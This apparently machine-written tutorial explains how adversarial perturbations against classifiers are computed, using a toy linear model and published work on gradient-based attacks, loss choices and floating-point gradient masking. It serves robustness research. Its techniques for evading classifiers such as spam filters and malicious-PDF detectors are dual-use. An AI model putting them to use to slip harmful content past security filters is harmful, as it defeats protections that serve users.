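# Sensitivity Estimation and Perturbation Selection in Adversarial Attacks

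## What an adversarial example is, and the two steps of making one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input (a photograph, an email, a PDF file) to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker starts from an input that the classifier classifies correctly and adds a small change, called the perturbation and written $\delta$. The attacker does this after the model has been trained and does not alter the model.

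Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had classified correctly. The changes were hardly visible, but AlexNet labelled the altered versions "ostrich". They also compared their perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth of that size, computed for that specific network, made it misclassify the digits every time. The direction in which each pixel changes evidently matters far more than the size of the change, and most of the work in an attack is finding that direction.

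A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the ideas concrete. It takes four features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 - 1.6$$

If $s$ is positive, the answer is class A; otherwise it is class B. At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), $s$ is 2 − 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the answer is A. An attacker who wants B must lower $s$ by at least 0.4 while changing the four features as little as possible.

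### The problem the attacker wants to solve

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $t$ the answer the attacker has chosen, and $\|\delta\|$ the size of the perturbation. The attacker is looking for the smallest perturbation that makes the model answer $t$. For images, Szegedy and colleagues had also required every pixel of $x+\delta$ to stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the result is not a valid picture.

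An attack is targeted if it must produce a chosen answer $t$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so the condition becomes $F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that an attacker can always get an untargeted example by running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to $x$. With only two classes, as in the toy classifier, the two kinds of attack are the same.

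Many attacks instead fix a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed, and push the model's output as far as possible within it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) gave a practical reason for doing this. A defender can easily stop an input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes by shifting the threshold a little, so an attacker with budget left over should aim for a mistake the model makes with high confidence.

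Both versions need some vocabulary for what comes out of a model. A neural network's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ A function called softmax converts them into scores, which are positive and add up to 1, so that people read them as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest score. In the toy classifier, $s$ serves as the logit, and the score for class A is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, or 0.60 when $s$ is 0.4. The logit can be calculated from the score, so both give the same information.

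The predicted label is a poor guide for a search because it changes abruptly. As $x_1$ decreases from 0.5, the toy classifier outputs A until $x_1$ reaches 0.4, then switches to B. The attacker needs a number that changes smoothly with the input, and so raises or lowers a loss to change the label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of one class's score, which is 0.51 for class A in the example. Raising the loss of the correct class gives an untargeted attack, and lowering the loss of the class $t$ gives a targeted one.

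The gradient of such a number lists its derivatives with respect to every input feature. For $s$, the gradient is (4, −3, 2, 1), the weights in the formula, and it is the same at every input. This is true of any linear classifier. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the gradient an attacker finds at one point becomes less reliable as the input moves away from that point.

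### Four measures of size

"Smallest" means nothing until the attacker picks a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. Four are in common use. L0 counts the features that changed. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Two perturbations that both turn the toy classifier's answer into B show how much hangs on the choice:

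| Perturbation $\delta$ | $s$ afterwards | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.12, 0, 0, 0) | −0.08 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05) | −0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first change is smaller under L0 and L1, while the second is smaller under L2 and L∞. In an image, the first would be one visibly altered dot and the second a faint haze over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner, who built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, say that none of these perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Researchers use them largely because earlier researchers did and because they are easy to compute with.

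The L∞ column may also help explain why inputs with many features are so easy to attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear model has $n$ features with weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. In the toy example, this shift is 0.05 × 2.5 × 4 = 0.5, which is the drop from 0.4 to −0.1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with the same average weight and change per pixel, the output would shift by 98, although the L∞ size of the perturbation would still be 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

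### Why the exact answer is out of reach

For the toy classifier, a line or two of algebra gives the smallest perturbation in any of the four norms. For a neural network, as Papernot and colleagues noted, the problem is non-linear and non-convex. Non-convex means, roughly, that the landscape the attacker searches has many valleys, and walking downhill may not lead to the deepest one.

The source of the trouble is easiest to see in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing in advance which units are on and which are off reduces the network to a linear formula much like the toy's, and finding the smallest perturbation (in L1 or L∞, say) is then a routine calculation. But each unit adds a split into two cases, on and off, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identifies this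 splitting as the bottleneck as the number of units grows. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

More efficient solvers avoid trying them all. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that works on the linear part first and splits on a ReLU only when necessary. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that this algorithm could still take a few hours to check a single example on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units.

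*Reluplex* helps explain the slowness by proving that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that the attacker's problem, deciding whether any perturbation within a given L∞ budget changes a ReLU classifier's answer, is also NP-complete. The result extends to targeted attacks and to other norms. Both proofs concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard the attack is on an ordinary photograph or rule out fast methods that find approximate solutions.

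Attackers usually find perturbations that are close to the minimum size. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared true minimum perturbations with those found by Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for Reluplex to analyse. Under L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. That average covers only the searches that finished, 38 out of 90 on the ordinary version of the network, so it may not hold for the harder cases. In many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum of its objective. Starting from random nearby points did not help much. A small push towards the true answer did, but an attacker wouldn't know the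 true answer. For most purposes, though, a perturbation 12% larger than necessary works just as well.

### The two steps

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) introduced the description of these approximate methods as two repeated steps. The paper mainly proposes a defence, defensive distillation, and uses the two steps to describe the attacks it is meant to resist. In the first step, direction sensitivity estimation, the attacker evaluates how sensitive the class is to a change in each input feature. In the second, perturbation selection, the attacker uses those sensitivities to choose $\delta$. If the model gives the target answer on $x+\delta$, the attacker has an adversarial example. Otherwise, the attacker replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$ and repeats both steps.

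For the toy classifier, the sensitivities at the starting point are 4, −3, 2 and 1. Suppose the second step is to move the most sensitive feature by 0.06 in the direction that lowers $s$. Then $x_1$ drops to 0.44, $s$ falls to 0.16, and the answer is still A. The attacker estimates the sensitivities again and gets the same values, because the classifier is linear. Lowering $x_1$ again, to 0.38, gives $s$ = −0.08 and the answer B. The total perturbation is the one in the first row of the table above.

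Papernot and colleagues drew the scheme from two existing attacks that differ in both steps. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the gradient of the loss and moves every feature by the same small amount. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues takes the derivatives of all the network's outputs and changes only a few features. The distillation paper describes the fast gradient sign method as minimising Euclidean distance, which looks like a slip, since Goodfellow and colleagues derived it for the L∞ norm.

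The division is useful because the two steps depend on different things. How well attackers can estimate sensitivities depends on how much of the model they can inspect. How they should use those estimates to choose a perturbation depends on the norm and on which changes the input can tolerate. The division describes what attackers do without explaining why it works, and people apply it loosely. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, present it as the general procedure for attackers with full access, but they classify the whole fast gradient sign method as sensitivity estimation, even though taking the sign of the gradient and multiplying it by $\varepsilon$ selects the perturbation.

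The two-step pattern was also in use ten years before it was named. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who cannot see inside a linear spam filter but can send it test messages and learn whether each one gets through. Each feature has a cost, which reflects how much changing it spoils the sales pitch. Their method for continuous features first estimates the filter's weights from the points where its answer flips, then changes the single feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. In the toy example, with equal costs, that feature is $x_1$. They proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost of evasion, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

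Biggio and colleagues extended the approach to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, and tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each round of their attack computes a gradient, moves the input a fixed distance against it, and moves the result back to the edge of the budget if it falls outside. They worried that the gradient might lead into regions with no training data, where a classifier's output means little, so they added a term that draws the input towards known harmless samples.

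In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the strict condition $F(x+\delta)=t$ with a penalty. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise $c\|\delta\|$ plus the loss for the target class, and searched over values of the constant $c$. Their attack also alternates between measuring sensitivity and changing the input, but it fits the two-step account less neatly because the optimiser combines gradients from several rounds to choose each change.

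### What the attacker can see

Papernot and colleagues assumed in the distillation paper that the attacker either knows the model's parameters or can build a similar model. Weaker attackers must get sensitivities another way. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, the same group had ranked attackers in five levels, from those who hold the training data and the full network down to those who have only some recorded inputs and outputs. That ranking puts everyone who can send queries in a single level. Later classifications, such as the one in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), separate attackers who get scores back from those who get only labels. The difference is large, so four levels are worth distinguishing.

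In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate its exact local sensitivities in the first step, by reading (4, −3, 2, 1) off the toy classifier or computing the gradient of a network. The second step can then use these values. Any setting with less access is black-box.

An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate each sensitivity by querying the model. For example, raising $x_1$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises $s$ from 0.40 to 0.44, and the ratio of the two changes is 4, which is the correct sensitivity. The second step is the same as before, but uses these estimates. The attacker can also use the returned scores to check after every move whether the attack is making progress.

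If the model returns only labels, the same experiment reveals nothing, because the label is still A. The label changes only at the boundary between the classes, so the attacker has to find that boundary. Starting from the original input, the toy model's label flips when $x_1$ falls by 0.10, or $x_2$ rises by 0.133, or $x_3$ falls by 0.20, or $x_4$ falls by 0.40. A shorter distance means higher sensitivity, and the inverses of these four distances are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. Measuring each distance takes a series of queries. In the second step, the attacker can test whether a candidate works but cannot tell how close a failed one came.

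An attacker who can't query the real model must get the sensitivities elsewhere, usually from a substitute model trained on similar data. Suppose the substitute has weights (3.5, −3.2, 1.5, 1.4). These differ from the real weights but have the same signs, so an attacker who moves every feature by 0.05 against the sign of its weight gets exactly the perturbation in the second row of the table, which also works on the real classifier. The errors in the weights would matter more to an attacker who wanted the smallest possible perturbation. The second step and the check that ends the loop both run entirely on the substitute, so the attack itself is the first test against the real model.

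## Measuring sensitivity with full access to the model

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its sensitivities with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train it. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, and backpropagation computes how much the loss changes with each weight. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the calculation back to the input to get the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each feature. Goodfellow and colleagues could call their attack fast largely because backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently.

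A very small network is enough to show how the calculation runs. Papernot and colleagues used one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through the sigmoid $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They set the usual additive constants, the biases, to zero:

$$h_1 = \phi(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2), \quad h_2 = \phi(w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2), \quad F = \phi(w_{31}h_1 + w_{32}h_2)$$

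The slope of a sigmoid whose output is $h$ is $h(1-h)$. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the output to $x_2$ is a sum over the two paths that lead from $x_2$ to $F$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = F(1-F)\,\big[\,w_{31}\,h_1(1-h_1)\,w_{12} + w_{32}\,h_2(1-h_2)\,w_{22}\,\big]$$

Backpropagation evaluates this from the output end. It starts with $F(1-F)$, multiplies by $w_{31}$ and $w_{32}$ to get the sensitivity to each hidden unit, then multiplies by the slopes of the hidden units, and finally uses $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$. The formula for $x_1$ differs only in using $w_{11}$ and $w_{21}$ in this last step, so nearly all of the calculation can be reused. With 784 pixels, one forward pass to get the values of the units and one backward pass still give every sensitivity, using a few times as much computation as classifying the image once.

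Computing the input gradient for the toy classifier takes only two stages. Its cross-entropy loss for class A is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score 0.60, and the derivative of this loss with respect to $s$ is $-(1-p)$, or −0.40. Multiplying by the weights (4, −3, 2, 1) gives an input gradient of about (−1.61, 1.20, −0.80, −0.40). The attacker can therefore increase the loss by raising $x_2$ and lowering the other three inputs.

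### The Jacobian

A loss condenses all of a model's outputs into one number before anyone differentiates it. The Jacobian keeps the outputs apart: it has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it from the input end. If $H_k$ stands for the outputs of layer $k$, then for unit $p$ of that layer

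$$\frac{\partial H_{k,p}}{\partial x_i} = f'_{k,p}\big(W_{k,p}\cdot H_{k-1} + b_{k,p}\big)\;\Big(W_{k,p}\cdot\frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

where $W_{k,p}$ holds the weights leading into the unit, $b_{k,p}$ is its bias and $f'$ is the slope of its activation function. The recursion begins at the input, where the derivative is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for every other feature, and ends at the output layer. It requires a network without cycles and activation functions that have a slope, which training by backpropagation requires anyway.

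The Jacobian can be computed forwards or backwards with the same result, but the number of passes differs. Working forwards takes one pass for each input feature, and working backwards takes one for each output. An MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and 10 classes has a Jacobian of 7,840 entries, which takes 784 forward passes or 10 backward ones, though software can run many of these in parallel. The computation time hardly matters at that size, since Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial example in under a second and spent most of that time choosing pixels from the finished matrix. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the Jacobian has about 150 million entries and takes 1,000 backward passes, compared with one for the gradient of a loss.

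The Jacobian of the logits shows how every class responds to every feature, so the attacker can choose the target class after computing it. The gradient of any loss follows from this Jacobian by simple arithmetic, but a single gradient does not contain enough information to recover the Jacobian's separate rows.

Papernot and colleagues trained their two-input network to compute AND, the logical function whose answer is 1 only if both inputs are 1. They round fractional inputs to the nearest whole number, so (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both count as (1, 0), and the correct answer for both is 0. The network outputs 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. A change of 0.06 in $x_2$ (the paper prints it as 0.05) turns a correct answer into a confident wrong one. The average slope of the output over that step is 14.

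With a single output, the Jacobian has one row and two columns. The entry for $x_2$, plotted over all possible inputs, forms a narrow ridge that is flat on either side, and (1, 0.37) lies near the ridge. An attacker who computes the derivative there finds that a slight increase in $x_2$ will change the output a lot. The derivative is small when either input is close to 0, so Papernot and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4). They see the derivative as useful for ruling out unpromising regions as well as for finding promising ones.

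### Which number to differentiate

Part of that ridge comes from the output sigmoid. Its slope $F(1-F)$ is 0.10 where the output is 0.11, 0.25 where the output is 0.5, and 0.05 where the output is 0.95. Even if the sum entering the last unit rose at a steady rate, the measured sensitivity would more than double and then drop to a fifth of its peak. Softmax has the same effect in classifiers with many classes. Papernot and colleagues therefore differentiated the ten logits of a digit classifier when attacking it, and reported better results than with the softmax scores.

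The same problem affects the most common attack loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient of cross-entropy for a correct class $y$:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

This is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian. The weight on the correct class is negative, so following the gradient lowers its logit, and the weight on each wrong class is its score $p_i$. If the model is very confident in the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the weights are close to 0.

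Carlini and Wagner avoided this by differentiating logits directly. The untargeted form of their loss is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its weights are always +1 and −1, however confident the model is. It does depend on the scale of the logits, which has nothing to do with the model's decisions: multiplying every logit by 10 changes no answer but makes the loss ten times as large. Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still upset an attack that uses it. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) removes the dependence by dividing by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third largest, $z_{(3)}$:

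$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For example, a three-class classifier might output logits (9, 5, 1), where the first class is correct, while a second classifier always outputs logits ten times as large.

| Loss | Value at (9, 5, 1) | Value at (90, 50, 10) | Weights on the three logit gradients at (9, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.0183, 0.0180, 0.0003 |
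| Logit difference | −4 | −40 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.0625, 0.125, −0.0625 |

The last column also shows that the losses push the logits in different directions. Cross-entropy raises all the wrong logits in proportion to their scores. The logit difference uses only one wrong class, and DLR lowers the third class's logit because that increases the denominator and brings the ratio closer to zero. Leaving out the other logits hurts the attack if the strongest rival at the start is not the easiest class to reach.

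Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. With the best standard version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the logit difference and 50.47% for DLR. With their own version, which adjusts the step size automatically, the averages were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. On individual models, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so the main advantage of DLR is that its worst results are less bad. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained against L2 attacks.

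All three losses cost the same, one forward and one backward pass, so an attacker has little reason to rely on cross-entropy alone.

### When rounding erases the gradient

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder the many attacks that use only the signs of its entries, since the signs do not depend on its size. But PyTorch and similar software normally compute in single precision, a 32-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart. If a program adds less than half that gap to 1, the result rounds back to 1.

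Softmax performs exactly this kind of addition. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe the problem in terms of a margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the wrong ones taken together:

$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

In single precision, $1 + e^{-m}$ rounds to 1 once $m$ passes about 16.6. The computed score is then exactly 1, and the weight $p_y - 1$ in the gradient is exactly 0. This happens at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and at about 36.7 in double precision.

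The weights on the wrong classes stay nonzero at much larger margins, because the software computes them without adding them to 1. They become too small to represent only at a margin of roughly 88. For logits (9, −9, −9), where the margin is 17.3, standard software returns a loss of 0 and a weight of 0 for the correct class, whose true weight is about $-3\times10^{-8}$. It correctly returns $1.5\times10^{-8}$ for each of the two wrong classes. An attacker who follows this gradient raises the wrong logits but gets no information about how to lower the correct one.

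How much harm that does depends on which logits vary with the input. Suppose the toy classifier has two logits, $s$ for class A and a constant 0 for class B, and the formula for $s$ is multiplied by 50. This changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the smallest successful perturbation. But $s$ is now 20 at the starting point, so the weight on class A rounds to 0. Class B's logit is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient, so the computed gradient is exactly zero for all four features. The true gradient is about $10^{-7}$ × (−4, 3, −2, −1), which still gives the correct directions and proportions.

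Barron and colleagues fix the error by computing the weight on the correct class as the negative of the sum of the other weights, so that nothing is added to 1. Their experiments concern training rather than attacks, and they say such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

On easy tasks, however, ordinary models can have gradients of exactly zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones, without any defence against attack. They then ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. On one ResNet-20, a common type of image network, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. On a smaller network with three convolutional layers, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones, and on a linear classifier it was never zero. Some models appeared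 to withstand perturbations of unlimited size. This shows that the attack failed, since an attacker with no size limit could replace a picture of an empty bubble with one of a filled bubble.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax layer, from which the chain rule passes them back to every pixel. They attribute this to both 32-bit arithmetic and TensorFloat-32, a shorter format that NVIDIA hardware uses for convolutions. The scores they report fit the two thresholds. Every gradient was non-zero for the empty bubbles on the three-layer network, where the wrong class had an average score of around $10^{-21}$. That is far below the point where the correct class's weight disappears, but still large enough not to become zero itself. Where all 500 gradients were zero, the wrong class's score was zero too. The ResNet-20 produced fewer zeros when its training set included faint and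 partial marks, giving a zero first gradient for only 23 of the filled and 156 of the empty bubbles. To attack the others, they used a version of DLR adapted to two classes, since there is no third logit to divide by.

Rounding can make a weak model look strong by turning small gradient values into zeros. Croce and Hein attacked a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made the attack far more effective. Other models have misleading gradients because of how a defender built or trained them, and that problem needs separate treatment.

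Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked which constant is best. They multiply all the logits by $c$ before computing cross-entropy. While the model is still classifying the input correctly, the part of the gradient that matters most is

$$c\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})$$

where $p$ is the leading score after scaling and $z_{(2)}$ is the second-largest logit. If $c$ is large, $1-p$ shrinks exponentially and rounding swamps it. If $c$ is small, the factor $c$ itself makes the product small. Yu and colleagues choose the value that makes $c(1-p)$ as large as possible, since that makes the worst-case rounding error smallest in proportion. With only two classes, this means scaling the logits until the gap between them is about 1.28, which gives a leading score of 0.78. Their loss recomputes the constant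 at every step. An earlier loss by two of the same researchers simply scaled the gap between the top two logits to 1.

In 100-step PGD attacks on 15 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new loss lowered robust accuracy more than plain cross-entropy did on every model. The difference was between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points on 14 of them. On the other, whose gradients Croce and Hein had found to be almost all zeros, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.12% with the new loss.

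These results support the diagnosis for that one model much better than for the rest. Even for that model, the special scaling was unnecessary, because the ordinary logit difference lowered robust accuracy to 40.07%. For the other 14, rounding may not be the main cause of the improvement. Rescaling the logits also changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes, so it would alter the direction of the attack even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in double precision would help separate the two effects, but the published comparison omits that test. Recomputing the constant at every step gained less than 0.2 points over the earlier loss on each of the 15 models. All the experiments were untargeted, although the theory also covers targeted attacks.

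### Second-order sensitivity

The measures described so far all use first derivatives of a loss or an output. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues proposed local distributional smoothness, which instead measures how far a small perturbation can shift the whole set of scores. They compare the scores before and after the perturbation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

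With no perturbation the divergence is therefore at its minimum, and its gradient there is zero. The first useful information lies in the second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian, $H$, with a row and a column for each feature:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Among perturbations of a given L2 size, the one that changes the scores most lies along the leading eigenvector of $H$, the direction that $H$ stretches most. For an MNIST image, $H$ has 784 × 784 entries, more than 600,000, but the eigenvector can be approximated without computing them all. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ turns it towards the leading eigenvector, and each multiplication needs only the gradient of the divergence at a point slightly displaced from $x$. In practice, one or two multiplications give a usable approximation.

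In the toy classifier, $H$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.24, times the matrix of pairwise products of the weights. Its leading eigenvector is proportional to (4, −3, 2, 1), so the second-order measure gives the same direction as the ordinary gradient. With more classes the two can differ, because the loss gradient depends on the correct class's score relative to the others, while $H$ counts all changes in the scores equally.

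This measure has the advantage of not requiring the correct label. The drawback for an attacker is that $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give the same value, so the measure identifies the most sensitive line but not which direction along it leads to a mistake. In the toy classifier, one direction changes the model's answer to B and the other increases its confidence in A. Miyato and colleagues used the measure during training to make models smoother around their training examples, not to build an attack.

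### A sensitive feature may not be an important one

A feature's sensitivity is a derivative, so it measures how much a slight change in that feature would change the model's output. This can be quite different from how much the feature's current value contributed to the decision. The features with the largest sensitivities are therefore not necessarily the ones that mattered most to the model's answer.

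For the input (0, 0.2, 1, 0.5), the toy classifier's $s$ is 0 − 0.6 + 2 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.3, so the answer is A. The answer depends heavily on $x_3$, which contributes 2 to the sum; setting it to 0 would change the answer to B. The feature $x_1$ contributes nothing, yet its sensitivity is 4, twice that of $x_3$. The attacker still can't use $x_1$ at this input, because lowering $s$ would require $x_1$ to go below 0, outside the allowed range.

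The AND network shows the opposite mismatch. At (1, 0) it outputs 0 only because $x_2$ is 0, and raising $x_2$ to 1 would change the output to 1. But the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is small there, because the output barely changes until $x_2$ gets close to the ridge. An attacker who ranked features by their derivatives at that point could easily overlook $x_2$.

Sensitivities do not always look meaningful to people either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The signs of its weights give exactly which way to change each pixel to do the most damage under L∞. The researchers drew these signs as an image and judged that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

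## Choosing the perturbation from known sensitivities

An attacker who has the gradient $g$ of a loss still has to decide which features to move and how far. Close to the original input, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the $\delta$ that maximizes the sum on the right while staying within the budget $\varepsilon$. The best $\delta$ depends on the norm that measures the budget, and for a single step we can derive it in a few lines of algebra.

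### The best single step under each norm

Under L∞, each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. Feature $i$ adds the most to the loss, $\varepsilon|g_i|$, when it moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The best step therefore moves every feature by the same amount, however sensitive it is, and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

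Under L2, the features share the budget, so moving one further means moving others less. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and equals it only when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best step is therefore $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which moves each feature in proportion to its sensitivity.

Under L1, the absolute changes can add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and each unit of change in feature $i$ adds $|g_i|$ to the loss. The best step puts all of the change into the most sensitive feature, because the same amount of change in a less sensitive feature would add less to the loss.

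In the toy classifier, the attacker has to lower $s$ by 0.4, so each changed feature moves opposite to the sign of its weight in (4, −3, 2, 1). The distance to the boundary is 0.4 divided by the sum of the absolute weights in L∞ ($0.4/10 = 0.04$), by the length of the weight vector in L2 ($0.4/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.073$), and by the largest absolute weight in L1 ($0.4/4 = 0.1$).

| Best step under | $\delta$ | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
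|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.04, +0.04, −0.04, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| L2 | (−0.053, +0.040, −0.027, −0.013) | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| L1 | (−0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three perturbations bring $s$ to exactly 0, where the answer becomes B. Each is the smallest of the three only in its own norm.

L0 also needs a limit on each feature, because it counts the changed features but ignores how far they move. Without such a limit, changing a single feature with nonzero sensitivity could produce an arbitrarily large gain in a linear model. If feature $i$ can move at most $c_i$ in the useful direction, it adds at most $c_i|g_i|$ to the gain. The best step with $k$ changes moves the $k$ features with the largest $c_i|g_i|$ to their limits. With a limit of 0.05 per feature, changing $x_1$ lowers the toy classifier's $s$ by 0.2, adding $x_2$ brings the drop to 0.35, and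 adding $x_3$ brings it to 0.45. The attacker needs all three features at this limit, but would need only one if the limit were 0.1.

In images, the limit usually comes from the range of valid pixel values, and it differs from pixel to pixel. At the earlier input (0, 0.2, 1, 0.5), the most sensitive feature, $x_1$, is already at 0 and can't be lowered. Raising $x_2$ to 1 would lower $s$ by 2.4, and lowering $x_3$ to 0 would lower it by 2, so $x_2$ is the first choice even though its sensitivity is only the second highest. In an L1 step, once the most sensitive feature reaches the end of its range, the rest of the budget goes to the next most sensitive one.

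The norms also differ in how much the loss can rise as the number of features grows. If all $n$ features have sensitivities of magnitude $m$, the best L∞ step raises the loss by $\varepsilon m n$, as before, but the best L2 step raises it by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$ and the best L1 step by $\varepsilon m$. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, these gains are in the ratio 784 : 28 : 1. Under L∞ each added feature can change by the full $\varepsilon$, while under L1 all the features must share a total change of $\varepsilon$. The L∞ gain is so much larger because a perturbation of fixed L∞ size becomes larger in the other norms as features are added. For example, changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation of L2 length 7.

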